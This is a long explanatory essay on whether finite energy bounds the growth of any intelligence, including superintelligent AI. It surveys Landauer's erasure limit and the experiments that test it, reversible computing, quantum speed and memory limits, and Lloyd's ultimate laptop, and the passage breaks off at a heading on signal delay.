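# Energy and resource limits on the expansion of any intelligence

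## What the limit claim says and the quantities it uses

Every living thing and every machine runs on energy, and each can reach only a finite supply. Some writers conclude that any intelligent agent, whether an animal, a human society or an artificial system, must eventually stop growing however capable it becomes, and that several such agents will end up competing for the same supply. The claim matters most for superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a system might overcome most of the obstacles that stop people, but physical law would still constrain it.

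No single founding text sets out the whole argument. Its parts come from the physics of computation, growth economics, cosmology and work on superintelligence. Put together, they run as follows, with "free energy" standing for energy that can still do work:

1. The free energy any agent can reach is finite.
2. All activity, computing included, spends free energy.
3. All agents draw on the same sources.
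4. Agents keep expanding until something stops them.

Therefore every intelligence's expansion has a bound, and rivals meet at the same bound.

The two halves of the conclusion, the bound and the rivalry, depend on different premises. Premises 1 and 2 establish the bound, but only if "spends" means "spends at least some minimum amount". If each thought used half as much as the one before, an agent could use 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … of a finite supply, which never exceeds the whole, and go on thinking for ever. The bound therefore requires a minimum amount of energy for each activity. For computing, the usual candidate is the Landauer limit, the least energy that must become heat when a computer erases one bit. Premises 3 and 4 are needed for the rivalry, because an agent that stops growing early still has a bound but never reaches it or competes with others there.

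Sandberg (1999) makes the case from physics in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a review of what very large computers could be like. He argues that physical law constrains intelligent beings whatever their motives, culture or technology. He lists four constraints: how densely memory and processors can be packed, how fast the elements can switch, how long signals take to cross the machine, and how much energy must be supplied and then removed as heat. Reversible computing, which uses steps the machine can undo, avoids the energy constraint in principle, although correcting errors and taking in new information still use some energy.

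Sandberg also gives a reason to believe premise 4. If the parts of a civilization compete for a resource, each of them gains by enlarging the supply. They grow until they fill the available niche, the growth creates new demands, and the cycle repeats until physical or technological limits end it or the civilization "enters into another regime". The argument applies only if an agent has internal or external competitors, so it does not cover a lone agent with a modest goal.

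Premise 2 has to hold for brains as well as for machines. Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, count as computation any physical process that acts on information held in states of matter, so a cell copying its DNA and a processor adding two numbers both qualify. Both therefore face the same constraints of capacity, energy and substrate (the material that does the computing, including its extent in space). This is good support for premise 2, but it gives no support to premise 3 because the zones they describe are local environments, each with its own supply.

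Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) give the most direct recent statement of the bound in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*. They argue that any constant positive growth rate exhausts the Earth's energy and then the Sun's, in a time roughly inversely proportional to the rate. Their model takes growth as an input, so it shows what follows if premise 4 is true but gives no reason to think that it is. They name several things that might slow AI down first, including more expensive electricity, more efficient hardware and a shortage of training data.

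### Energy, free energy and entropy

Physicists measure energy in joules. Lifting an apple by one metre takes about one joule. Power is the rate at which energy flows. Its unit is the watt, which is one joule per second. World energy statistics use the exajoule (EJ), which is 10¹⁸ joules.

Free energy, the energy available to do work, can run out even though total energy is conserved. Heat does work only as it flows from something hot to something cooler. The oceans hold vast amounts of heat, but a ship cannot run on it because the water and its surroundings are at nearly the same temperature. A joule of heat can yield at most 1 − T_c/T_h joules of work, where T_h is the temperature of the hot source and T_c that of the surroundings, both measured in kelvin from absolute zero. With surroundings at 300 K (a warm room), heat at 600 K can yield up to half its energy as work, and heat at 310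 K about three per cent.

Entropy measures disorder or missing information, in joules per kelvin or in bits, and it never falls in an isolated system. Burning coal or running a chip turns concentrated energy into heat spread out at the temperature of the surroundings. No technology can concentrate that heat again without using more free energy than it recovers, so a machine or a planet has to get rid of it as waste heat.

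Official figures measure energy, so they are a rough guide to free energy. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook 2025* (IEA, 2025) counts nuclear power as three times the electricity it produces, on the assumption that reactors convert a third of their heat to electricity. Reactors generated 2,835 terawatt-hours in 2024, or about 10 EJ, which the report lists as 31 EJ. It lists the 2,073 terawatt-hours from solar panels as 7 EJ, with no multiplier. According to a foreword to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), two-thirds of the world's energy supply is wasted as heat. Nearly all of the other third also becomes heat, after it has moved a car or lit a room.

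### Four kinds of limit

A stock is a fixed quantity of energy, in joules, that an agent can use up. A flow is energy that arrives at some rate, in watts, as sunlight does. Nachtrieb and Smith compare a stock to a fuel tank. The largest stock they find on Earth is the deuterium in seawater, a heavy form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could use as fuel. They estimate it at 15.8 × 10¹² EJ, which would last about 25 billion years at present rates of energy use.

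A stock limits the total an agent can ever use, but not how fast it can use it. A flow limits the rate of use. An agent living on sunlight can keep going for as long as the Sun shines, but it cannot use more power than its collectors receive. Over billions of years the distinction becomes less clear, because the Sun produces its light by using up a stock of hydrogen.

There is also a limit on the **speed of growth**, which can bind while plenty of energy remains unused. On Earth it comes from the time people or machines need to build power stations, and between the stars it comes from the speed of light. Nachtrieb and Smith imagine a civilization filling a sphere of radius X, with stars scattered evenly through it. Its power is proportional to X³, so if the frontier moves at speed v, power grows by a fraction 3v/X each year. Since v cannot exceed the speed of light, c, growth at a constant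 rate r is possible only while X is smaller than 3c/r. At three per cent a year that radius is 100 light-years, and at fifteen per cent it is 20. Beyond it the sphere can keep growing, but not fast enough to sustain the same percentage rate, so Nachtrieb and Smith overstate the limit when they write that light speed halts expansion.

The last kind of limit is on **one agent's share**, which physics alone does not determine. Two agents that divide the Sun's output face the same limit on the rate of use, but one may hold nine-tenths of the output. How much each can have depends on what the other takes, and so on force, law, bargaining or who got there first. This limit can bind early. Two companies may fight over one grid connection on a planet where almost all the sunlight goes uncollected. When there is spare supply, though, one agent can grow without reducing what another has. Any competition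 that follows from "rivals meet at the same bound" is about shares, even though the phrase seems to describe the total or the rate.

### Three senses of "convergence"

People often say that intelligences "converge" on energy. This could refer to at least three claims, each of which can be true while the other two are false.

One is that agents want the same resource. Instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals pursue the same means, predicts this. Two civilizations around distant stars might each want all the starlight they can get, but if neither can reach the other, they share no source. They may also end up with different amounts of power. Most stars in the Milky Way are dimmer than the Sun, as Ćirković (2016) points out in a review of how astronomers classify civilizations, and if one of the two stars is a hundred times fainter than the other, its civilization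 will stop at a hundredth of the power.

Agents can also tap the same source for different purposes. Airlines and plastics makers both depend on the world's oil wells, but airlines use the oil for energy, while plastics makers use its carbon and hydrogen as raw material. They also use different amounts. Of the 193 EJ of oil that the world used in 2024, the IEA counts 32 EJ as raw material of this kind, compared with about 14 EJ for all energy use in aviation.

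The third claim is that agents end at similar levels of use or efficiency. A human brain and a modest laptop both run on about 20 watts, though the brain needs sugar and oxygen and the laptop needs electricity. If that electricity comes from a nuclear plant, they don't share an original energy source either. Similar power levels may be a coincidence, but similar efficiency could have a cause, because two computers that have never exchanged a signal could both approach the Landauer limit.

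Premise 3 is about shared sources. Evidence that agents want the same resource does not establish it, because the agents must also be able to reach the same supply.

### The Kardashev scale and a ladder of powers

Discussions of very large energy use nearly always borrow a ranking of civilizations that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 in "Transmission of Information by Extraterrestrial Civilizations", a paper on the search for radio signals from other civilizations. Ćirković quotes the definitions. A Type I civilization has a technological level close to Earth's in 1964 and uses about 4 × 10¹² watts. A Type II civilization can harness the energy its own star radiates, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. A Type III civilization has energy on the scale of its own galaxy, about 4 × 10³⁷ watts.

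Later writers changed the first type. In the version now current, which Nachtrieb and Smith also use, a Type I civilization commands all the energy resources of its home planet. The change is large. Humanity was at Type I by Kardashev's definition when he wrote, and now uses about five times the power he gave for it; by the later definition it is still far short. In 1973 the astronomer Carl Sagan suggested a decimal version that starts Type 1.0 at 10¹⁶ watts and adds 0.1 for every factor of ten, which amounts to

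K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

for a power P in watts. (Sagan's wording concerned power for interstellar communication. Others apply the formula to all power.) Ćirković puts humanity in 2012 at 0.72.

Centauri Dreams' *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014) also notes an ambiguity in the definitions. A Type II civilization might be one that harnesses its star, or one that uses a comparable amount of energy from any source. On the second reading, a civilization could reach Type II on fusion fuel without harnessing its star. For the limit claim, a Kardashev type therefore gives a rate of energy use and need not identify the source.

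The scale is also not evidence that civilizations climb it. Ćirković stresses that Kardashev meant it as a practical guide to what a search might detect, though Ćirković thinks it has proved more valuable than that. He expects humanity to reach Type I soon by astronomical standards, unless a catastrophe intervenes. Kardashev did, however, calculate that a civilization like ours would reach Type II in 3,200 years at one per cent growth a year. He assumed that growth rate, which is premise 4 in numerical form.

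Four powers recur in the arguments about these limits, and the table adds Kardashev's figure for a galaxy. Sources disagree on the figure for world energy supply. Nachtrieb and Smith use 633 EJ a year, or 20 terawatts (a terawatt is 10¹² watts). That matches the sum of the main entries for 2024 in the *World Energy Outlook 2025*, which gives a total of 654 EJ. Most of the gap is the 19 EJ of firewood and similar fuels that poor households burn in simple stoves. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* gives 646 EJ for 2024 and 655 EJ for 2025, while the Energy Institute reports only that supply in 2025 exceeded 600 EJ. These figures range from about 19 to 21 terawatts, a negligible difference here because each power in the table is thousands or billions of times the next smaller one.

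| | Power (watts) | Multiple of the line above | Type on Sagan's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 20 | – | – |
| World energy use | 2.0 × 10¹³ | 1 trillion | 0.73 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 8,700 | 1.12 |
| Output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 billion | 2.06 |
| Kardashev's Type III | 4 × 10³⁷ | 100 billion | 3.16 |

Humanity uses as much power as a trillion human brains would. The about eight billion brains that exist run on some 160 gigawatts (a gigawatt is 10⁹ watts), less than one per cent of that. The next step up the ladder, from present use to all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, is the smallest. It is a factor of 8,700, or about thirteen doublings.

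## The least energy a computation must turn into heat

The bound on an agent's thinking depends on each step using some minimum energy, and in the 1950s engineers assumed that computing had such a minimum. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, recalled in *Zig Zag Path to Understanding* (1994) that it seemed natural to assume every elementary logic step needed about kT of energy, where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The product kT is roughly the energy of one particle's random thermal motion, so a signal with much less energy would be lost in the noise.

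*Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (Landauer, 1961) tied a computation's unavoidable heat to operations whose input cannot be worked out from the result. The simplest such operation is erasing a bit.

### One particle in a box

A single gas particle in a box at temperature T can store one bit. A thin partition divides the box in half, and the particle represents 0 when it is on the left and 1 when it is on the right. Erasing the bit means ensuring that the particle ends up on the left, whichever side it started on. The procedure must be the same in both cases, because one that depended on the starting side would need a separate record of the bit, and that record would then need erasing too.

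1. Remove the partition, so that the particle can roam the whole box.
2. Push a piston in slowly from the right until the particle has only the left half.
3. Put the partition back and withdraw the piston through the empty half.

Only step 2 takes work. A single particle in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V, so halving the volume V₀ at constant temperature takes

W = ∫ (kT/V) dV, from V₀/2 to V₀, = kT ln 2.

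The particle's energy depends only on the temperature, which has not changed. All the work therefore leaves through the walls as heat.

That covers one device. The general argument uses entropy, which for Ω equally likely states is k ln Ω. Before the erasure the bit has two possible states and an entropy of k ln 2. Afterwards it has one possible state and an entropy of zero. Total entropy cannot fall (this is the second law of thermodynamics), so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain an entropy of Q/T when they absorb heat Q, which gives

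Q ≥ kT ln 2.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, derive the same bound for a memory of N bits, NkT ln 2, using only the conservation of energy and the second law, so the bound does not depend on particles or pistons.

At 300 K the limit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. At 3 K, close to the present temperature of empty space, the limit is a hundredth as large, and one joule can erase up to 3.5 × 10²² bits.

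A refrigerator on Earth cannot capture that saving. To move heat Q from a chip at 3 K into a room at 300 K, even a perfect refrigerator needs 99Q of work, so the room receives 100Q, exactly what it would have received from a chip running at 300 K. The temperature that counts is that of the place where the heat finally goes. (Whether an agent should therefore wait for the universe to cool is a separate dispute.)

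Strictly, the bound applies to the entropy a computation must get rid of, and releasing heat is only the usual way to do that. Bennett and his co-authors state that removing one bit of error uses up one bit of negentropy, the amount by which a system falls short of its maximum entropy. A store of blank memory or aligned magnetic spins could absorb the entropy without any heat flowing. Such stores are also finite, so computation would still be limited, but by the supply of negentropy rather than by heat.

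### Laboratory tests

For fifty years nobody could test the limit, because 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules is too little heat for a thermometer to register. That changed after physicists learned to use a particle's recorded path and the forces on it to calculate the heat it gives off, and to trap single particles in force fields they designed.

A group in Lyon ran the first test in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes it in full. The group held a silica bead, two micrometres across, in water with a laser beam that jumped between two points 10,000 times a second. The bead could rest at either point, so its position stored one bit. An energy barrier of more than 8kT separated the two points. To erase the bit, the group lowered the barrier to about 2.2kT and moved the cell of water so that the flow pushed the bead towards the left point with a steadily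 growing force. Then they stopped the flow and raised the barrier. They repeated each version of the procedure a few hundred times.

Slower erasures gave off less heat. A curve fitted to the best-tuned runs levelled off at 0.72kT for an infinitely slow erasure, compared with Landauer's limit of 0.693kT. The individual points had errors of about 0.15kT. The limit applies to the average heat over many runs. Some individual runs gave off less, and a few absorbed heat, because random collisions with water molecules can push the bead across without outside work.

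This first test had a weak point. The bead did not always end in the left well, and an erasure that succeeds with probability p has a lower bound:

Q ≥ kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

When erasure succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the bound falls to 0.49kT. Bérut and colleagues accounted for this by averaging only over the runs that ended in the correct well, which only approximates a perfect erasure. They also used a simulation, rather than a measurement, to estimate the heat from moving the barrier, which came to about a tenth of the limit.

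Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, removed the main weakness. A camera located a fluorescent particle every 10 milliseconds, and a computer set voltages that pushed the particle as if it sat in a double well of the chosen shape. With a barrier of 13kT, every erasure succeeded. Extrapolated to infinitely slow cycles, the average work was 0.71 ± 0.03kT. In a control, they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but did not tilt the wells, so the particle could end on either side and no information was lost. The control took 0.05 ± 0.03kT of work, against a prediction of zero. This shows that the work in the erasure comes from halving the number of possible states, not from moving the particle.

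Later tests used electrical circuits, nanomagnets and single atoms. In *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime*, Aimet, Tajik and colleagues (2024) extended the tests from single bits to a many-body quantum system. They suddenly separated two coupled clouds of ultracold rubidium, then tracked how much entropy one stretch of the resulting quantum field gained and how much energy it passed to the rest. The results matched the theory, which supports a general relation between entropy and energy from which Landauer's limit follows, though the experiment did not erase a bit.

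*Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, reports that experimenters have also used memories with unequal wells, which can take less than kT ln 2 of work to erase. Writing to such a memory offsets the saving. If the partition in the box gives state 0 two-thirds of the volume and state 1 one-third, erasing a random bit to 0 takes only half of kT ln 2 at best. But writing a 1 afterwards means compressing the particle into half the volume it had, which takes kT ln 2. A random bit is a 1 half the time, so writing takes half of kT ln 2 on average, and a full cycle of writing and erasing averages kT ln 2 again.

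In the tests, the heat released by careful erasure fell to the limit but, on average, not below it. The tests cannot rule out every conceivable device that might do better. Ruling those out still requires the second law.

### What speed adds

Nobody can wait for ever for a bit to clear. Stochastic thermodynamics, the branch of physics that studies heat and work in small fluctuating systems, gives the price of hurrying. For a particle that moves through a thick medium, as the bead does in water, the least average work to erase a bit in a time τ is

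W = kT (ln 2 + B/τ),

provided that the memory ends in equilibrium. B is comparable to the time the particle needs to drift from one well to the other by chance. For the Lyon bead, the fit gave a B of about 8 seconds, so an erasure lasting 12 seconds cost twice Landauer's limit.

B depends on the device, and much faster devices exist. In *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) used a tiny beam that vibrates in air about 1,090 times a second, and came within one per cent of the limit in roughly a fifth of a second. Their fitted B of 4.2 swings implies that the energy required reaches twice the limit only when the erasure takes less than about 6 milliseconds.

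The formula fails for still faster erasures. The beam needs about two swings to exchange heat with the air. If the erasure is over sooner, the heat has no time to leave, the memory warms up as it is squeezed, and the least average work rises from kT ln 2 to kT, 44 per cent more, not counting the work for the motion itself. Barros and colleagues searched for good fast procedures by training a neural network on a simulation, then tried the results on the real beam. The work these procedures required grew more slowly with speed than the formula predicts. They might not be the best possible, and nobody has proved what the best is for lightly damped systems like this one.

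### Computing without erasing

Most logic gates in use today discard information. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs. For random inputs, the input pair has an entropy of 2 bits and the output has an entropy of 0.81 bits, so the gate loses 1.19 bits and must release at least 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules as heat at 300 K.

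The Toffoli gate takes three bits, a, b and c. It passes a and b through unchanged, and flips c if a and b are both 1. If c starts as 0, the third output is a AND b.

| Inputs a, b | AND gate | Toffoli gate with c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The Toffoli gate never sends two different inputs to the same output, and applying it a second time restores the original bits. Because the gate loses no information, Landauer's argument sets no minimum on the heat it must produce.

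The difficulty is the leftovers. A long calculation built from such gates fills the memory with intermediate results, and clearing them would cost as much as the ordinary gates would have. Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, found the way out. Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, showed that any general-purpose computer can do its work in three stages: compute while keeping every intermediate result, copy the answer onto blank memory, then run the first stage backwards. To find a AND b AND c, with blank bits w, v and r:

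1. Set w to a AND b, with a Toffoli gate.
2. Set v to w AND c, with another.
3. Copy v onto r.
4. Repeat step 2, which returns v to 0.
5. Repeat step 1, which returns w to 0.

The machine now holds the inputs, the answer in r, and two blank bits ready for reuse. In principle, clearing w and v in steps 4 and 5 need not produce any heat, because their contents were not random. Bennett points out that such a record is redundant with the machine that produced it, and the machine can use this redundancy to undo the record, which it could not do with a tape of truly random data.

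The same distinction explains why ordinary computers waste so much energy. In *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011), Bennett notes that erasing random data is not wasteful in itself, since it only moves entropy from the memory to the surroundings. But the bits inside a running program are not random, because the input determines them. Erasing them adds entropy to the surroundings without reducing the entropy of the memory. In the box, this is like removing the partition when the particle's location is already known, then using energy to push the particle back.

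### What reversible computing still costs

Running a computation backwards takes extra time and memory. Bennett's simplest scheme uses 2T steps for a computation that would otherwise take T, plus temporary memory proportional to T. Other schemes need less memory but more time.

Answers also accumulate in memory. To reuse the memory holding an old answer, an agent must erase it and release at least Landauer's minimum heat for each bit, unless it still has the inputs and runs the whole calculation in reverse. An agent with finite memory that keeps observing an unpredictable world must eventually erase data it cannot recompute, which releases at least the same heat per bit.

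Friction also produces heat, though in theory a reversible computer can avoid it completely. *Conservative Logic* (Fredkin and Toffoli, 1982) bases its logic on the reversibility of physical law and describes a model computer made of perfectly elastic billiard balls that bounce off one another and off fixed walls. This computer runs at full speed without producing heat, but it is extremely delicate. *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* (Earley, 2022) cites Bennett's finding that the changing gravitational pull of turbulent gas in nearby stars would scramble the balls' motion within about a hundred collisions.

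A more robust machine, like the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, tolerates thermal noise and drifts forwards under a weak push. The heat it releases per step is proportional to the push, so weakening the push slows the machine and brings that heat closer to zero.

Earley proves that for any reversible computer in contact with its surroundings, the least heat per step is proportional to the speed. Noise keeps putting the machine into wrong states, which it must correct to keep going, and each correction exports entropy. Running at half speed halves the heat of a given calculation and doubles its duration, so the power falls to a quarter.

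This makes it worthwhile to use many slow parts instead of a few fast ones, and it changes how computing speed grows with a machine's size. Heat has to leave through the machine's surface, which grows as the square of its radius r, while the number of parts grows as the cube. An irreversible computer can only compute as fast as it sheds heat, so its total speed grows as r². Earley finds that a reversible computer's total speed grows as r^(5/2), while the speed of each part falls as 1/√r. If the radius grows tenfold, an irreversible machine does 100 times as much per second. A reversible machine does 316 times as much, though each part runs at about a third of its former speed. The advantage is modest and matters most for very large machines.

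Errors may also limit how far slowing down can help, since Earley's result gives only the least possible heat. Suppose that noise flips stored bits at a steady rate per second. A slower machine then suffers more flips per step, and its heat per step at speed v looks like

h = αv + β/v,

where α measures friction and β the cost of repairing the flips. This has a minimum of 2√(αβ), and running any slower makes matters worse. For a given machine that is a floor, but no law fixes its height, because better memories make β smaller. The Lyon bead shows how quickly. With a barrier of 2.2kT it jumped between wells by itself about every 10 seconds, and with a barrier of just over 8kT about every 3,000. Errors as rare as one in 10¹⁵ steps add about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits of entropy per step, so repairing them needs only that fraction of kT ln 2.

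*Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment that moved electric charge slowly through a resistor and released much less heat than kT ln 2 when no information was lost. This supports the idea behind reversible circuits, but moving charge through a resistor is much simpler than running a program. Everyday chips release far more heat than kT per operation. Bennett's *The Thermodynamics of Computation* (1982) attributes this to the energy they use to hold memory stable, keep signals clean and in step, and switch as fast as possible.

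### Norton's objections

Some philosophers and physicists doubt that Landauer proved his principle. The best known is John Norton, a philosopher of physics. In the 1990s, he and John Earman criticized the use of the principle against Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so gets work out of a gas at a single temperature, which would break the second law. The standard answer is that the demon must eventually clear its memory, which takes as much work as it has gained. Earman and Norton reply that if the demon is assumed to obey the second law, the appeal to erasure is unnecessary, and if it does not obey that law, a principle derived from it cannot stop the demon.

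Bennett considers this the best objection and concedes much of it. He agrees that Landauer's principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, though a useful one. The circularity is a problem for anyone trying to prove the second law from ideas about information. But to establish a limit on computation, we can assume the second law, which is well supported by evidence from engines and chemistry, and the bound on erasure follows.

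Earman and Norton also describe a demon that never seems to erase anything. It follows one routine if it finds the molecule on the left and another if the molecule is on the right, and each routine can be undone. Bennett answers that both routines end by returning to the same first instruction. Two different earlier states then lead to the same state, so the merging is an erasure and must release the same minimum heat.

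Norton later challenged the derivation itself in "Eaters of the Lotus". He argues that a memory cell holding a definite bit has its particle on one side, and that its entropy is the same whichever side that is. In his view, assigning the cell an entropy of k ln 2 because nobody knows the bit treats ignorance as a physical property of the cell. He attributes the heat to removing the partition, and argues that nobody has shown that every possible erasure must include this step.

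Norton has a point about the single cell. The most convincing reply is that the laws of motion never turn two different states of the whole world into the same state. If a procedure leaves the cell in the same condition whether it held 0 or 1, the difference must survive in the surroundings. Over a long run of erasures of unpredictable bits, the range of possible states of the surroundings must grow by one bit per erasure, and the average heat follows from that. This still assumes that statistical entropy governs heat, which most physicists accept but Norton disputes.

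Whether the unavoidable heat comes from measurement or erasure is still disputed. *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) attributes it to measurement. For an agent that keeps measuring and clearing its memory, that would mainly change the step at which it must produce heat.

Another of Norton's arguments would instead strengthen premise 2. He argues that thermal fluctuations disrupt any molecular machine operating without dissipation, so completing even a reversible step reliably takes more than kT ln 2. If he is right, every step has a minimum dissipation. Bennett answers that a drifting machine can slip back and recover, needing only a very weak push to keep it moving forwards on average. The control experiment by Jun and colleagues measured near-zero work, which fits Bennett's view. It does not settle the matter, because the method counts only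 the work done on the particle and leaves out the energy used by the camera and computer that controlled it.

### What premise 2 can claim

Erasing information has a minimum heat output, as premise 2 requires. An agent that erases N random bits in surroundings at temperature T must release at least NkT ln 2 of heat into them, however advanced its technology. No one has found a fixed minimum for logical steps in general. Landauer himself came to stress this, and his *Information is Physical* opens with the statement that computers have no unavoidable energy consumption per step.

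Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, derives a minimum power for a given level of intelligence by assuming that intelligence is at most proportional to the number of irreversible operations. He argues that planning merges many imagined futures into one decision and overwrites memory in the process. Bennett's construction shows that a machine can do this merging reversibly if it keeps its inputs, so the assumption needs a separate justification. Perrier lists the assumption among the limitations of his work.

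A finite supply of energy therefore limits how much information an agent can erase more strictly than it limits how much the agent can compute. An agent that computes reversibly, ever more slowly and with ever fewer errors, has no known limit on the number of steps it can take per joule. But if its memory is finite and it neither erases information nor takes in any more, it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on.

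## Limits on speed, memory and size

A computer that erased nothing would avoid Landauer's limit, but it still could not run arbitrarily fast or store arbitrarily much. Under quantum mechanics, the energy it contains limits its speed, and its energy and size together limit its memory. Existing machines are far below these limits. A large machine would be constrained much sooner by the time signals take to cross it and by the need to remove heat.

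### Speed

A computer takes a step when it moves from one state to another that a measurement could reliably tell apart from it. Margolus and Levitin (1998), in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system with average energy E needs at least

t = h / 4E

to make such a move. Here h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E counts upwards from the lowest energy the system can have.

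Their simplest example shows where the formula comes from. A quantum system can combine the energies 0 and 2E in equal parts, so that its average energy is E. Each part behaves like a clock hand that makes (energy/h) turns a second, so the zero-energy hand stands still and the other makes 2E/h turns a second. The system becomes fully distinguishable from its starting state when the two hands point in opposite directions, which takes half a turn of the moving hand, or h/(4E) seconds.

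This system only flips back and forth. A system that runs through a long series of different states is at best half as fast, taking at most 2E/h steps a second, or about 3 × 10³³ for each joule. Sharing the energy among many processors does not raise the total, because each processor then runs more slowly. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) shows that a system with some chance of being in every possible state never quite reaches the limit, and thermal noise tends to put systems in this condition.

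The mathematician Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit in 1962, mc²/h bits a second for a computer of mass m. *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics* (Gorelik, 2009) gives this as about 10⁴⁷ bits a second for each gram. Bremermann pointed out that even a computer with the mass of the Earth, at 10⁷⁵ bits a second, could not work through all of the roughly 10³⁰¹⁰ black-and-white patterns on a grid of 100 by 100 squares. His conclusion holds, but critics say he misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time when he derived the limit. Sandberg cites Landauer's warning that such formulas are easy to jot down but cause trouble when people publish them.

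The newer theorem also has a gap when people apply it to computers, because it does not limit how many logic gates can run in a given time. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum system that runs any number of gates in roughly the time the formula allows for one flip. An internal clock tracks the calculation's progress, and its reading is spread over many steps at once. As this spread-out reading advances, the machine passes through only about three fully distinguishable states, however many gates it runs. The timing of each gate is very uncertain, but the timings are correlated, so the gates still act in the right order.

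Jordan's example is consistent with the theorem, but it shows that a computation can take more steps than the theorem counts. A speed limit for computers therefore needs further assumptions, such as a maximum number of quantum bits in a given space. The 2017 review *Quantum speed limits* accepts this. Since Jordan's clock needs an extra quantum bit for every step, the size of the clock that the machine can hold limits the advantage. His objection therefore casts more doubt on the exact figure than on whether a limit exists.

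### Memory

In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, who had been studying black holes, proposed a limit on information. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E, including the energy of its mass, can hold at most

I = 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where ħ is h/2π. Sandberg converts this to 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits multiplied by the mass in kilograms and the radius in metres. A proton could hold 44 bits. The limit exists because a finite region with finite energy has only so many states that quantum uncertainty leaves distinguishable. Black holes reach it exactly, as *Dimensional Equations of Entropy* (2015) notes.

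Physicists still debate what the formula covers. In quantum theory, even an empty region has infinite entropy because of fluctuations at ever-shorter scales near its boundary. Modern versions therefore subtract the empty region's entropy, as *Quantum Shannon Theory* (2016) explains. Horacio Casini proved one such version. *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023) calls it widely accepted, but finds that it does not fully capture Bekenstein's idea that size and energy limit information.

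### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, asked what these limits would allow a computer of one kilogram and one litre. Its mass is equivalent to

E = mc² = 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules,

and at the faster, back-and-forth rate of 4E/h this gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

In a real laptop, almost all of that energy is in the mass of the atoms and isn't used for computing. To use it, the ultimate laptop has to turn all its matter into radiation, and Lloyd compares the resulting memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Radiation at temperature T in a volume V has energy aT⁴V, where a is 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ in SI units. With 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules in a litre, T is 590 million kelvin, nearly 40 times the temperature at the centre of the Sun.

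The temperature also gives the memory capacity. Radiation has an entropy of 4E/3T, and dividing this by k ln 2 gives 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. Lloyd counts only light, but says that including other particles would change the result only slightly. Bekenstein's formula gives a much looser limit of about 10⁴² bits for the same litre.

*On the Interpretation of Energy as the Rate of Quantum Computation* calls the laptop a hypothetical limiting case, and Lloyd says there is no guarantee that anyone will ever reach such limits. From outside, the machine would look like a ball of hot plasma, but its operator would have to control its exact quantum state, which nobody knows how to do. Lloyd's estimate for a kilogram of ordinary matter is more useful. If each atomic nucleus stored one bit, and the machine processed bits using electrical forces between nuclei and electrons, it could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations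 a second. That rate is about fifty billion times lower than the plasma's, and reaching it would still require control over single atoms throughout the machine.

### Energy held and energy spent

The laptop in Lloyd's calculation contains 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules, and computing does not use them up. A logic gate can take energy from a battery and return it after the step, much as a pendulum keeps its energy from one swing to the next. One joule held in a machine allows up to 3 × 10³³ steps in every second that the machine runs, whereas one joule turned into heat at 300 K allows at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures in total and cannot be used again.

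The speed bound limits how fast an agent can think with a given amount of energy. If the agent never had to turn any of that energy into heat, the bound would not limit the number of steps it could take over time. The bound therefore does not show that each activity uses up a minimum amount of energy, as premise 2 requires.

The laptop consumes energy because it must correct wrong bits and send the resulting entropy out through its surface. Lloyd calculates that it would overheat unless it made fewer than about one error in ten billion operations. Even at that error rate, it would need 4 × 10²⁶ watts flowing through it, slightly more than the Sun's output, so he concludes that it would have to run below its maximum speed. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, extend the point to all computers, finding that at any fixed error rate, the free energy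 used for corrections grows at least in proportion to the length of the computation.

### Signal delay

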